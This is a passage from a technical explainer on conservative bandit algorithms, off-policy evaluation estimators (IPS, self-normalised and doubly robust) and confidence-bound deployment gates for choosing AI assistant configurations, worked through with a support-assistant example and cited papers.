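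Other work removed the linear model. In *Conservative Contextual Bandits*, Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2025) use a general regression method, which could be a neural network, to predict the cost of each option. Their algorithm, C-SquareCB, checks the constraint by adding up the predicted costs of past choices and including a correction for the total prediction error. This suits requests that arrive as free text, where nobody can list in advance the features that make a question hard. But the correction requires a limit on the total prediction error, which is harder to justify for a large network than for a regression with ten weights.

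### Checking less often, or on every request

A manager may look at the results only every few days. Garcelon and colleagues therefore also studied a constraint that applies only at regular checkpoints. The learner can fall below the floor between checkpoints as long as it recovers by the next one. They proved that the constraint affects regret less as checkpoints become less frequent, until the regret matches that of an unconstrained learner.

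Each baseline request adds 0.04 to the support assistant's budget, so with 500 requests left before a checkpoint, the learner can be 20 solved requests below the floor and still recover by using the baseline. In the earlier example, plain UCB was below the floor for nearly 400 requests, but never by more than about three solved requests, and it would have passed a first checkpoint at request 500 without any correction. With four alternatives that all solved 40% of requests, plain UCB would have failed that checkpoint, and a rule with checkpoints would have had to switch back to the baseline in time to pass it.

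Some operators need a stricter, per-round constraint because a cumulative one lets good results in one month offset bad ones in the next. A per-round constraint requires the mean reward of every choice to be at least (1 − α) times the baseline's. If the options are unrelated, an untried configuration could have a mean of zero, so the learner can never show in advance that trying it is safe, and it can't learn more about the configuration without trying it.

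Lin and Moothedath (2026), in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits*, avoid this problem by starting with actions very close to the baseline. Each action in their setting is a vector of numbers, so the learner can blend the baseline action with a small random vector. The random vector's weight, ρ, has an upper limit that is always below α. The rewards show how small changes in each direction affect the outcome, and the linear model uses them to predict the effect of larger changes.

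Their method also shares what it learns among related tasks, such as support assistants for 20 different companies. Each task has its own d weights, but all the weight vectors are combinations of the same r basic patterns. With 20 companies, 50 features and three patterns, the learner estimates about 210 numbers instead of 1,000. With 10,000 rounds per task, the blended stage lasts 100 rounds. The learner then picks the best action under its current estimate, which it updates after about 1,000 and 3,200 rounds. Lin and Moothedath prove that, given enough data, every choice satisfies the per-round constraint with high probability. The regret over M tasks is of order √(rMT), compared with dM√T for learning each task separately.

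These proofs assume that the feature vectors are independent Gaussian draws, even after the blended stage, when the learner chooses them. Lin and Moothedath call this assumption restrictive for the later stages and plan to remove it. Both the safety result and the regret bound depend on it, so I would not rely on either for a live system yet.

Blending is also impossible for many AI configurations. An operator can move a sampling temperature slightly away from its current value, but can't build a configuration that is 96% one model and 4% another. The closest substitute is the cautious A/B test described earlier, which sends a random 5% of requests to the alternatives. This test satisfies a per-round constraint on the policy, but it does not protect the customers who get a bad alternative.

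### Limiting the loss in absolute terms

The constraints so far are proportional, so the loss they allow grows with traffic. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (October 2026) uses an additive constraint instead. Its algorithm, DUET, keeps the expected loss relative to the baseline within an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. It is designed for choices made of several parts, such as a retriever, a prompt and a model, where the learner sees a separate loss for each part it used. A choice among single configurations is the simplest case. DUET doesn't use context.

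DUET sends a share of the rounds to a learner and the rest to the baseline, starting with half each. After every round, it runs two tests on estimated losses. If the learner's loss exceeds that of the best option in hindsight by more than the learner's current loss budget, DUET doubles the budget and restarts the learner with a smaller share. If instead the baseline's loss exceeds that of the best option by more than four times the budget, DUET doubles the learner's share. The share therefore grows only after the learner has an estimated lead over the baseline large enough to offset what it could lose with the larger share.

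Like *Best of Both Worlds*, DUET needs a baseline that tries every option. If the support assistant's baseline gives each of the four alternatives 1% of requests, the guarantee allows an expected 48 extra failures in 10,000 requests and 62 in a million. Randomizing the baseline adds about 57 failures in 10,000 requests and 5,700 in a million. Both totals are still much smaller than the 400 and 40,000 that the 5% constraint allows.

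DUET's guarantee about learning is weaker. The bound on its regret against the best option contains the cube of a logarithmic factor. With the unknown constant set to 1, the bound for the support assistant exceeds the total number of requests, even at a million requests. The baseline guarantee also holds only in expectation at a given horizon, so a single run can lose more than it allows. CLUCB's guarantee holds with high probability for all rounds of a run at once.

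### When users only compare two answers

Many AI systems get feedback as preferences. The user sees two answers and picks one, which is often easier than rating a single answer. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (October 2026) studies conservative learning with this kind of feedback. Each answer x has a hidden utility f(x), and the probability that the user prefers x to y is

σ(f(x) − f(y)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

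This is the Bradley–Terry model. Only the difference between utilities matters, so adding the same amount to every utility leaves all the preferences unchanged.

That is a problem for CLUCB, whose check depends on the absolute reward the trials earned. One example in the paper has two answers per round, each with the features (1, u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. The true utility is ½ + g·u, and g is about 0.24 when α = 0.05. The baseline always shows the worse answer, so no choice can break the constraint. But the first features cancel when the learner compares two answers, so comparisons provide no information about the ½. The confidence ellipsoid therefore always contains a θ that replaces the ½ with zero. Under that θ, no answer is worth more than 0.24, while the floor rises by at least 0.475 per round.

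CLUCB's check then keeps rejecting harmless trials. CLUCB must use the baseline in at least 47.5% of all rounds, however long it runs, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. This happens even if the operator knows the baseline's utilities exactly. The check does work in this example if the learner measures every answer relative to the known baseline instead of from zero, because the unknown constant then cancels. The failure therefore doesn't show that conservative learning from preferences is impossible, or even that CLUCB's approach can't be fixed.

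The paper's own algorithm for linear utilities, MaxInP-BC, changes what the constraint measures. The score of an answer is its probability of beating the best available answer, so the best answer scores ½ and worse ones score less. In every round, the total score of the better answer in each pair so far has to be at least (1 − α) times the baseline's total score. The learner can check this from utility differences alone:

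1. It discards answers that are clearly worse than another one and proposes the remaining pair whose difference is most uncertain.
2. It computes c, an upper limit on how far any remaining answer can fall short of the best one. The better answer in the pair then scores at least ½ − c/4.
3. It adds this value to the budget and subtracts (1 − α) times the baseline's score. If the result is zero or more, the user sees the pair.
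4. Otherwise, the user sees the baseline's answer next to the remaining answer whose difference from it is most uncertain.

The last step also lets the learner keep learning during fallback rounds by pairing the baseline's answer with an uncertain one. Copying the usual fallback directly would show the baseline's answer twice, and the user's choice would be random. The pairing always satisfies the constraint, because only the better answer in each pair counts. However, the user may still see one good answer and one terrible one. The constraint therefore suits a product that shows two answers side by side, but it doesn't protect a customer who reads only the worse one. The paper leaves open a stricter version that would apply to every pair.

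The safety ratio in the experiments is the learner's total score divided by the baseline's. Each experiment ran for 10,000 rounds on 50 simulated problems:

| | Linear utilities | General utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Required ratio | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Lowest ratio without the constraint | 0.839 | 0.862 |
| Lowest ratio with the constraint | 0.991 | 1.014 |
| Regret relative to the unconstrained learner | 1.39 times | 2.69 times |
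| Regret of always using the baseline, relative to the conservative learner | 3.5 times | 2.47 times |

The second column uses BTIGW-BC, a version for nonlinear utilities that relies on a general prediction method. When α was at least 0.05, or when there were only ten possible answers, its regret was no higher than that of its unconstrained counterpart. Both conservative learners stayed well above the required ratio, so they were more cautious than necessary.

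These ratios are averages over the 50 problems, so a single run could have fallen below the floor without showing up in them. The experimenters also tuned the confidence widths on separate simulations. For MaxInP-BC they used 5% of the width that the proof requires, so the theorem doesn't explain the good safety results. An operator would need a similar simulation to choose the width, or would have to accept much slower learning with the full width.

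### Guarantees and their price

In this table, "cumulative" means that the constraint applies to the running total, and T is the number of rounds.

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUCB, from Kazerouni and colleagues | Cumulative expected reward at least (1 − α) times the baseline's in every round, with high probability | Linear rewards; known baseline means, or a lower limit on them | Baseline rounds up to order d²/[αr_l(Δ_l + αr_l)] |
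| Improved check, from Garcelon and colleagues | The same, or only at checkpoints | As for CLUCB | Same order, but a smaller margin for uncertainty |
| Reduction by Yang and colleagues | Cumulative expected reward | A bound on the learner's regret; a known gap between the baseline and the best option | A block of baseline rounds at the start |
| Rule by Du and colleagues | Cumulative realized reward, with certainty | A baseline reward that is known and never falls to zero | Extra regret that does not grow with T |
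| C-SquareCB, from Deb and colleagues | Cumulative expected reward, without a linear model | A limit on total prediction error | A correction for that error in the check |
| Shared representation, from Lin and Moothedath | Expected reward in every single round | Linear rewards with shared patterns; Gaussian features; actions that can be blended | About √T rounds close to the baseline |
| DUET, from *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* | Expected total loss against the baseline of order log T | A baseline that tries every option | A weaker baseline and a very loose bound on regret |
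| MaxInP-BC, from *Conservative Dueling Bandits* | Cumulative score of the better of two answers, with high probability | Bradley–Terry preferences; linear utilities | 1.39 times the regret in the main simulation |

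## Estimating an untried configuration from logs

A conservative bandit can work with fewer live trials if the operator has records of past requests. The operator can use these records in two ways, both called "replay".

Log replay evaluates a policy using only the logged rounds in which the policy would have chosen the recorded configuration. The rewards are real customer reactions to that configuration's answers. Re-execution runs a configuration offline on the recorded inputs and scores its new outputs. This works even for a configuration that nobody has used, but no customer has seen the answers. Fin's offline comparison, described earlier, is an example of re-execution.

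### Log replay

*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) sketched log replay for choosing news articles. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, worked out when it is accurate. The evaluator goes through the logged requests in order and determines which option the candidate would have chosen for each. If that matches the logged option, the evaluator includes the reward in the average, and otherwise skips the request.

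The average is accurate if the logging policy chose uniformly at random among the K configurations. Every round then has the same 1/K chance of a match, whatever the request, so the matched rounds are a random sample of all rounds. Collecting T matches takes KT logged rounds on average. With five configurations, 10,000 logged rounds yield about 2,000 matches for any candidate policy.

Log replay can also evaluate a learner, such as Conservative UCB, which updates only after matched rounds. Li and colleagues prove that, given a long enough log, the learner's history has the same distribution as in a live run. With a log of fixed length, the number of matches is random, which can introduce a bias. The operator also needs a suitable log first. If the support assistant collected one with an even random split among its five configurations, it would fall below its floor during collection, as in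 the A/B test described earlier.

A replayed learner also gets fewer requests per day than a live one. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) calls this time acceleration. A news article stays active for a few hours to two days, so a learner that sees a small fraction of the traffic has little time to learn about it. Replay therefore probably favors simple algorithms. Time acceleration matters less for configurations that stay the same for months.

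Li and colleagues tested log replay on the Yahoo front page, using about 40 million events from ten days in 2009, with about 20 articles available at any moment. The estimated click rate of the live policy was very close to its actual rate every day. For learning algorithms, unrecorded business rules prevented a direct comparison, so Li and colleagues calculated each algorithm's ratio of offline to live click rates and compared these ratios between algorithms. If log replay affects all algorithms equally, the ratios should rise and fall together with a slope of 1, and the measured slopes were 1.019 and 1.113. The logs and the live results came from the same days and the same articles, so the test is weak evidence of how well an old log predicts next month's traffic.

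### Weighting the recorded outcomes

Few operators choose configurations uniformly. More often the baseline handles most requests and the alternatives get a few percent each. Inverse propensity scoring, or IPS, corrects for this by giving more weight to choices that the logging policy rarely made. Let xᵢ be the context of request i, aᵢ the recorded choice, rᵢ its reward and pᵢ its propensity, the probability with which the logging policy made that choice. If the candidate policy would make the same choice with probability π(aᵢ|xᵢ), the weight and the estimate are

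wᵢ = π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / pᵢ

IPS = (1/n) · Σ wᵢrᵢ

Suppose a choice appears in the log 5% of the time and the candidate would always make it. Each round with that choice gets a weight of 20, so it counts as 20 requests. The weight cancels out how often the choice was logged, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over many possible logs.

This requires two conditions. The first is support, which means that the logging policy must give positive probability to every choice the candidate could make. If no request ever went to the agent setting, IPS returns zero for it because the logs contain no data on it, however well it might perform. The second is that the propensities are correct, so *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) records each one at the moment of the choice. Even a correct propensity, if tiny, gives its round an enormous weight, which can push the estimate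 arbitrarily far from the truth.

The self-normalised form divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of requests:

Self-normalised IPS = Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The weights have an expected value of 1, so the two denominators agree in the long run but differ a little in any single log. *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) shows that the self-normalised estimate converges to the true value as the log grows, but is slightly biased because the average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages.

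### The same 500 rounds, with very different precision

Suppose the operator has logged 10,000 requests, of which a random 5% went to a candidate that solves 80% of requests. The candidate should have answered about 500 requests and solved about 400. IPS estimates its solve rate with a standard error of about 0.039, and the self-normalised form with a standard error of about 0.018. A live test would need about 104 trials to match IPS and about 500 to match the self-normalised form, which is as many as the candidate already has in the log.

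The cause is chance variation in the number of matches, which is typically about 22 above or below 500. Suppose 530 requests happened to go to the candidate and it solved 424 of them, exactly 80%. The self-normalised estimate is 424/530 = 0.80. IPS gives each solved request a weight of 20 and divides the total by 10,000, which is the same as dividing 424 by the expected 500, so its estimate is 0.848. That is 6% higher because the candidate happened to receive 6% more requests than expected.

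Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, split the variance of IPS into parts that show the size of this effect. With a true solve rate ρ and a constant propensity p, the variance is

(1/n) · [ρ(1 − ρ)/p + ρ²(1 − p)/p]

In the example, the bracket is 3.2 + 12.16 = 15.36. The 3.2 comes from the variation between requests that succeed and requests that fail. The 12.16, nearly 80% of the total, comes from the random number of matches. Self-normalising removes this second term and leaves a standard error of √(3.2/10,000) = 0.018. All matched rounds have the same weight here, so the self-normalised estimate is their solve rate, which is also what log replay would give.

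If the candidate is five points better than the baseline, that gap is only 1.3 standard errors with IPS but 2.8 with the self-normalised form, so the operator can detect it more easily with the second.

IPS can also produce impossible estimates, such as a solve rate of 106% if all 530 requests had succeeded. Its precision depends on how the operator encodes the reward. Counting failures instead of successes lowers the standard error from 0.039 to 0.020 on the same log, because the second term in the bracket then contains 0.2² instead of 0.8². Swaminathan and Joachims point out that the self-normalised estimate always stays within the range of the observed rewards, and that adding a constant to every reward shifts the estimate by that constant.

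These oddities become dangerous when the operator uses IPS to pick the best of many policies, a problem Swaminathan and Joachims call propensity overfitting. Suppose that rewards are either 1 or 2 and that the logged system chose uniformly at random among ten options. A policy that happens to agree with the recorded choice on every request gets a weight of 10 each time, so IPS values it at 10 or more per request, although no policy can earn more than 2. The policy scores well because it matches the recorded choices, whether or not those choices were good. The operator can detect this from the average weight, which should be close to 1 but here is 10.

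Self-normalising doesn't always help this much. In synthetic experiments, *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) found that it reduced the error in some settings with very large weights, changed it little in others and slightly increased it in one.

### Predicting the outcomes the log lacks

Both forms of IPS ignore every request that went to another configuration. The direct method uses all of them. It fits a model r̂(x, a) that predicts the reward of option a on request x, then averages its predictions for the options π(x) that the candidate would choose:

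Direct estimate = (1/n) · Σ r̂(xᵢ, π(xᵢ))

The direct estimate needs no propensities, and its variance is usually much lower than that of IPS. But if the model is wrong on average for the choices the candidate would make, the estimate is wrong by the same amount, and a longer log doesn't remove this error.

The doubly robust estimate starts from the model's predictions and uses the matched rounds to correct them:

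Doubly robust estimate = (1/n) · Σ [r̂(xᵢ, π(xᵢ)) + wᵢ(rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ))]

For a request that went to another configuration, the weight is zero, so the method uses the prediction alone. For a matched request, it adds the prediction error multiplied by the weight. Dudík and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate is unbiased if either the model or the propensities are correct. Their proof assumes that the operator fits the model on separate data, so that its predictions don't depend on the rounds used to correct them.

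When an estimate combines a reward model with IPS, its bias is the product of the model's error and the relative error in the propensity. Suppose the operator recorded a propensity of 5%, but the true figure was 4% because some of the candidate's requests timed out and went to the baseline. The recorded propensity is then off by 20%, and IPS estimates 64% for a candidate that really solves 80%. A model that predicts 75% is 5 points too low. Combining this model with the wrong propensity gives 79%, which is too low by 5 points × 20% = 1 point.

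An example with uneven logging shows how the methods differ. Suppose the operator is more careful with technical questions, sending a candidate only 1% of them but 9% of account questions. Requests are split evenly between the two types. The candidate solves 90% of account questions but only 40% of technical ones, so its true solve rate is 65%. In a log of 10,000 requests, it handled about 450 account questions and 50 technical ones, and it solved 425 of these 500.

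| Method | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Solve rate of matched rounds, no weights | 85% | 1.6 points |
| Log replay after thinning | 65% | 4.8 points |
| IPS | 65% | 5.0 points |
| Self-normalised IPS | about 65% | 4.0 points |
| Direct method, model ignores request type | 85% | 1.6 points |
| Doubly robust, same model | 65% | 4.8 points |
| Direct method, model includes request type | 65% | 3.5 points |
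| Doubly robust, model includes request type | 65% | 3.5 points |

The two wrong estimates have the smallest standard errors, so an operator who judged the methods by precision alone would conclude that the candidate beats an 80% baseline, although it is 15 points worse.

Li and colleagues suggest thinning logs with uneven choices, which they call rejection sampling. The evaluator keeps only one in nine of the matched account questions, so that both types are equally represented. This leaves 100 of the 500 rounds, while weighting keeps them all. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) combines doubly robust estimates with a less wasteful form of rejection sampling to evaluate policies that change as they learn.

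The crude model still helps a little in the table, even though it predicts 85% for every request and is 45 points too high on technical questions. The weights correct its bias, and having some prediction reduces the variance compared with IPS, which amounts to predicting zero. But a single number can do better than 85%. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, study estimates of this kind, in which the prediction is the same constant β for every request. They prove that self-normalising is equivalent, for large logs, to setting β to the candidate's true value. The best constant is

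β* = Cov(w, wr) / Var(w)

and it is never worse for large logs. In the table's example, β* is about 0.45 rather than 0.65, because the technical questions carry most of the weight. Using it would lower the standard error from 4.0 to 3.7 points. In the earlier example with a constant 5%, β* equals the true value of 0.80, and there is nothing to gain. For very small logs, Jeunen and Gupta still regard the self-normalised form as a stable and convenient default.

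Dudík and colleagues tested the methods on nine public classification datasets, where they knew the outcome of every possible choice. They revealed the outcome of one randomly chosen label per example, hid the others and repeated this 500 times. IPS and the doubly robust estimate were unbiased, and the doubly robust one had the lower error. The direct method had a much larger bias because a linear model couldn't predict the outcomes well. The propensities were exactly right by design, so the experiment tested protection against a bad model but not against bad propensities.

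### Re-execution

None of these estimators can supply real outcomes for a configuration that handled no requests. The operator could instead treat the answer's text as the choice, rather than the configuration that wrote it. Each recorded outcome would then be weighted by how likely the new prompt is to produce that answer, relative to the old prompt. This rarely works for long answers. If the new prompt makes each word fragment of a 200-fragment answer 5% less likely, the weight of that answer is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Almost all weights would be close to zero, and the few answers with large weights would determine the estimate.

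Running the new configuration on the recorded requests is usually more practical. The operator scores the new answers with tests, reference answers, people or a language model. The configuration originally chosen doesn't affect these scores, so re-execution needs neither propensities nor random choices in the log. It also uses every request. If the scores were perfect, 10,000 recorded requests would give a standard error of 0.004 for a configuration that solves 80% of them, compared with 0.018 from the 500 matched rounds.

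The new run has to start from the same situation as the original. If the assistant looks up an order, the order system has to return what it would have returned at the time, even for queries that the old configuration never made. Retrieved documents must come from the version of the knowledge base used in the original run, because a later version may contain an article that someone wrote in response to the original request. A tool that issues refunds must not issue them again.

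In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) built this kind of restoration for language agents that search for evidence. Their snapshots contain the states of the tools and random number generators, the identity of the search index, and internal counters. They restored nearly 40,000 snapshots, compared the saved fields and the next tool response byte for byte, and found no mismatches. This puts the error rate below about 0.015% on each of two tasks, with 95% confidence. But their agents used a fixed local search index. They acknowledge that live services and irreversible actions need isolation or a faithful emulator, and that the check covers only the fields they listed.

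User replies are the hardest part to reproduce. Suppose the old configuration asked for an order number and the new one asks for an email address. The customer's recorded reply contains an order number, so it doesn't answer the new question. The operator then has to either stop scoring or simulate the customer's remaining replies.

Re-execution works best when a request takes one step and the score depends only on the answer, as in coding tasks with automatic tests. Running each of five models once on all 10,000 requests takes 50,000 runs and gives a complete table of outcomes. The operator can then look up the result of any router that chooses among these models, without further runs. If a router assigns one model to each of ten request categories, there are nearly ten million possible routers. The one with the best score will owe part of that score to luck, so it needs a check on fresh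 requests. The classification datasets also have a complete table of outcomes, and estimation is needed there only because the experimenters hide some of them.

The cost is the computing time for every run plus the grading, which can cost more than the runs when language models or people do it. Agents that take many steps are even more expensive, because each choice changes the situation in which the next is made. With three models to choose from at each of ten steps, a single request has 59,049 possible paths.

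### Calibrated counterfactual replay

Meng and colleagues deal with this by replaying only some decisions and predicting the rest. Their method, PCCC-RL, trains an agent that answers questions by searching, reading and checking claims. It estimates the credit of each decision, meaning how much the decision raised the final score compared with an alternative. It doesn't compare whole configurations, but an operator can use the same estimation step for that. It works as follows:

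1. The system saves a snapshot before each of the agent's actions.
2. A model trained on earlier batches predicts the credit d of each action.
3. Each action gets a selection probability q, normally at least 5%, and a random draw decides whether to replay it.
4. For a selected action, the system restores the snapshot twice. One branch repeats the original action and the other takes an alternative, and the same frozen version of the agent finishes both. The difference between their final scores is D.
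5. The estimated credit is d + (D − d)/q for a replayed action and d for all others.

The last step has the same form as the doubly robust estimate, with selection probabilities in place of propensities. The experimenters set these probabilities themselves, so they know them exactly and every eligible action has a chance of selection. The estimate is therefore correct on average even if the predictions are poor, as long as the system fixes them before it sees the new replays. Its variance is

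Var(D)/q + (1/q − 1)·(d − true credit)²

Better predictions reduce only the second term. The first remains because a single pair of branches is a noisy measurement. Individual corrections can also be large. If the prediction is 0.1, the replayed branches differ by 1 and q is 5%, the estimated credit is 0.1 + 0.9 / 0.05 = 18.1, although true credit never exceeds 1.

The system uses its limited replay resources on the actions where a prediction error would affect training most. The probability that it replays an action is proportional to the square root of the ratio of the action's importance to the resources needed to replay it. Importance combines the expected squared prediction error with the action's influence on the next update. Of two equally important actions, one that needs four times the resources is half as likely to be replayed.

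Meng and colleagues measured accuracy in a small artificial environment with 2,000 decision points, where they could calculate the true credit. The predictions alone had a typical error of 0.116, and the corrections reduced this to 0.067. Replaying all actions at the same rate did slightly better, at 0.065, but the targeted selection gave a 7% lower error in the training signal. All three errors are averages over 256 repetitions at each decision point, so they mainly measure bias, and a single estimate is far noisier.

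They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, now dated open model, on questions that require evidence from several passages. An answer counted only if it was correct and cited all the evidence.

| | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| PCCC-RL | 56.7% | 36.8% |
| Same replay access, no correction by selection probability | 52.5% | 33.0% |
| Ordinary training without replay | 51.8% | 31.0% |
| Difference after one update on identical records, with and without the correction | 0.12 points | 0.36 points |

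The gains in full training runs were consistent across all eight repetitions, but the differences after a single update were too small to distinguish from zero. In the full runs, the two methods collected different data after the first update, so the table can't show how much of the gain came directly from more accurate credit.

Replay roughly doubled the computation for the same number of original agent runs. At the largest computing budget that Meng and colleagues compared on MuSiQue, replaying all actions at the same rate reached 39.5% and targeted replay reached 36.8%, though results varied widely between runs. An operator with plenty of computing time may therefore gain little from targeted replay.

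For choosing a configuration, the same correction can combine cheap and expensive grading. Suppose the operator re-executes a candidate on 10,000 recorded requests, has a language model grade every answer and has people check a random 500. The estimate is the language model's average verdict plus the weighted corrections from the human checks. If the true solve rate is 80%, its standard error depends on how often the language model's verdict differs from the human one:

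| Wrong verdicts by the language model | Standard error | Human checks needed without the language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.011 | about 1,440 |
| 10% | 0.014 | about 780 |
| 16% | 0.018 | 500 |
| 20% | 0.020 | about 400 |

If a language model is wrong on more than 16% of answers, the estimate is less precise with it than with the 500 human checks alone. Meng and colleagues likewise warn that, in their method, a correction based on a bad enough prediction is noisier than one based on no prediction.

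The human checks also have to be accurate, because the weights correct only for which answers get checked. When Meng and colleagues corrupted 20% of the labels from their automatic checker, the MuSiQue score fell from 36.8% to 30.2%, about what the uncorrected method scored under the same corruption.

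## Confidence bounds that decide when a new policy may go live

An off-policy estimate can favor a new policy by chance, so a deployment gate lets a policy go live only when a confidence bound on its value passes a threshold. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh derived such bounds for logged data in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), which gave the approach its name.

### The cost of small propensities

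The version that Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, took from that work starts from the IPS estimate, the average of the weighted rewards wᵢrᵢ. It then subtracts a margin:

√(2V·ln(2/δ)/n) + 7b·ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

Here n is the number of records, V is the sample variance of the weighted rewards, and b is the largest possible weighted reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's true value is above the result. The formula is called an empirical Bernstein bound because it uses the data's variance.

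The first term is the ordinary margin for chance variation. The second, the range term, allows for rare, very large weighted rewards. The log may not contain any yet, and V would then be too small. The value of b is the largest reward divided by the smallest propensity. With rewards up to 1, a smallest propensity of 0.01, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 records, b is 100 and the range term alone is about 0.086, which is more than the five points (0.05) by which the new model beats the support assistant's baseline.

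The table shows lower bounds for the new model, which solves 85% of requests, if every request had the same chance of going to it:

| Propensity of the new model | Range term | Lower bound, counting solved requests | Lower bound, counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.004 | 79.5% | 82.3% |
| 5% | 0.017 | 72.3% | 78.6% |
| 1% | 0.086 | 51.5% | 65.9% |

The last column subtracts an upper bound on the failure rate from 100%. It uses the same log and gives a better result because IPS is more precise for rare events, as in the earlier example. Only one of the six bounds is above the baseline's 80%, and it requires sending a fifth of all traffic to an unproven model.

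### The Safe Exploration Algorithm

Jagerman and colleagues built a complete learner around this bound, the Safe Exploration Algorithm or SEA. It starts with a baseline that makes some random choices, and a candidate policy that is initially a copy of the baseline. Every round has four steps:

1. The deployed policy chooses an option, and the system records the context, choice, propensity and reward.
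2. The learner adjusts the candidate's weights to make rewarded choices more likely, giving more weight to choices with small propensities.
3. It computes a lower bound on the candidate's value and an upper bound on the deployed policy's value from all records so far.
4. If the lower bound is at least as high as the upper bound, the candidate replaces the deployed policy. Learning then continues with data from the new policy.

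SEA can therefore explore options that the baseline rarely chose, but only after a candidate policy has passed the confidence-bound check. Jagerman and colleagues designed SEA for problems too large for CLUCB, which has to solve an optimization problem for every choice. SEA needs only a gradient step and two bounds, so it also works with nonlinear models.

Suppose the support assistant sends a random 5% of requests to the new model and the rest to the baseline. The confidence bound would allow the new model to go live after about 72,000 requests if the operator counts solved requests, or about 22,000 if it counts failures. An operator with only 10,000 requests would normally run out before reaching either point.

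The experiments used datasets with known answers. In the classification tasks, the policy assigned a label and received a reward of 1 if the label was correct. In a noisy version, a correct label earned the reward 60% of the time and a wrong one 40%. In the ranking tasks, the policy ordered search results for simulated users, whose clicks served as rewards. The score for each query, between 0 and 1, was a standard measure of how well the top ten results were ordered. The baselines had learned from only 1% of the training data for classification and 0.1% for ranking.

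Jagerman and colleagues also ran SEA without confidence bounds, comparing only the two estimates. The table shows the total score above the baseline's after a million rounds of classification or ten million rounds of ranking:

| Task | SEA | SEA without bounds | An online learner without a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| USPS, 10 classes | 337,578 | 341,920 | 350,226 (UCB) |
| 20 Newsgroups, 20 classes | 540,070 | 564,201 | 564,285 (Boltzmann) |
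| RCV1, 53 classes | 282,127 | 322,481 | 283,491 (ε-greedy) |
| RCV1, noisy rewards | 21,777 | 25,313 | 5,222 (ε-greedy) |
| MSLR-WEB10K ranking, near-random clicks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 849,714 (RankSVM) |
| Istella-s ranking, near-random clicks | 0 | 0 | −138,289 (RankSVM) |

Jagerman and colleagues never saw a worse policy deployed, but the online learners sometimes fell below the baseline. On RCV1 with noisy rewards, ε-greedy, which usually takes the best-looking option and sometimes a random one, had still collected 1,362 fewer rewards than the baseline after 100,000 rounds. On Istella-s with near-random clicks, the online ranker was also behind the baseline by a statistically significant amount after 100,000 rounds. Its shortfall later grew but varied too much between runs to be statistically significant.

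The gate also missed large gains. With near-random clicks, SEA never released a new ranker on any of the three datasets, while the online ranker improved substantially on two of them. The confidence bounds probably didn't cause this, because SEA without bounds had exactly the same scores. More likely, the clicks were so noisy that the candidate trained on them never had a higher estimated performance than the baseline, even before the bounds were applied.

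SEA without bounds was also just as safe in every experiment and often learned faster. In these experiments, then, the bounds usually slowed learning only a little, but there is no evidence that the bounds prevented any harm.

### What the proof leaves open

Jagerman and colleagues define a safe learner as one whose average reward never falls below the baseline's, which is the conservative constraint with α = 0. Their theorem guarantees something narrower, that at any given time t, with probability at least 1 − 2δ (90% when δ = 0.05), SEA will not deploy a policy worse than the one in service.

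The theorem covers a single check at a time fixed in advance, but SEA checks after every round. With five checks at fixed times, the guaranteed probability that none goes wrong falls from 90% to 50%, and with ten it falls to zero. SEA may therefore release a worse candidate because one of its checks falls during a lucky streak, which a single check would probably have missed.

In practice the risk grows much more slowly, because successive checks share most of their data and the bound is loose. Under a normal approximation that leaves out the range term, the lower bound for one fixed policy fails about 0.3% of the time at a single check. If the operator checks after every request from the 1,000th to the 1,000,000th, the bound has about an 8% chance of failing at least once. That exceeds the stated 5%, though a bad policy goes live only if the bound is wrong by enough to meet the release condition.

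The simplest correction is to divide δ by the number of planned checks. For 30 daily checks, this increases the variance term by about 39% and nearly doubles the range term. But the operator has to fix the number of checks in advance, and the correction does not account for the data the checks share.

A more serious problem is that SEA evaluates the candidate policy on the same records it used to train it, whereas the bound is valid for a policy chosen independently of the data. SEA's training objective is the IPS estimate, and the gate subtracts its margin from that same estimate, so the decision to deploy is based on a training score.

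This exposes the gate to the propensity overfitting described earlier, and the margin is too small to prevent it. If each request in the support assistant's log was randomly assigned one of five configurations with equal probability, a candidate that memorized every successful choice would get an IPS estimate of 3.43 solved requests per request, five times the log's solve rate of 68.6%. Its lower bound would be about 3.36, so the candidate would pass the gate despite having learned nothing about new requests.

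A simple model can't memorize like this, and Jagerman and colleagues measured their policies on separate test data, so memorization doesn't explain their good results. But the theorem doesn't protect against it, and a large neural network could come much closer to this extreme. The usual precaution is to keep some records out of training and use them only for the gate.

### Bounds that remain valid under repeated checks

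A confidence sequence lets the operator check the results after every request and stop whenever they are clear. It gives an interval for each sample size, and with probability 1 − δ all of these intervals contain the true value. An ordinary confidence interval offers that guarantee only at one sample size chosen in advance.

Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, constructed such sequences for logged data using an imaginary gambler. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the claim that a policy's value is v. Each record multiplies the wealth by

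1 + λ₁(w − 1) + λ₂(wr − v)

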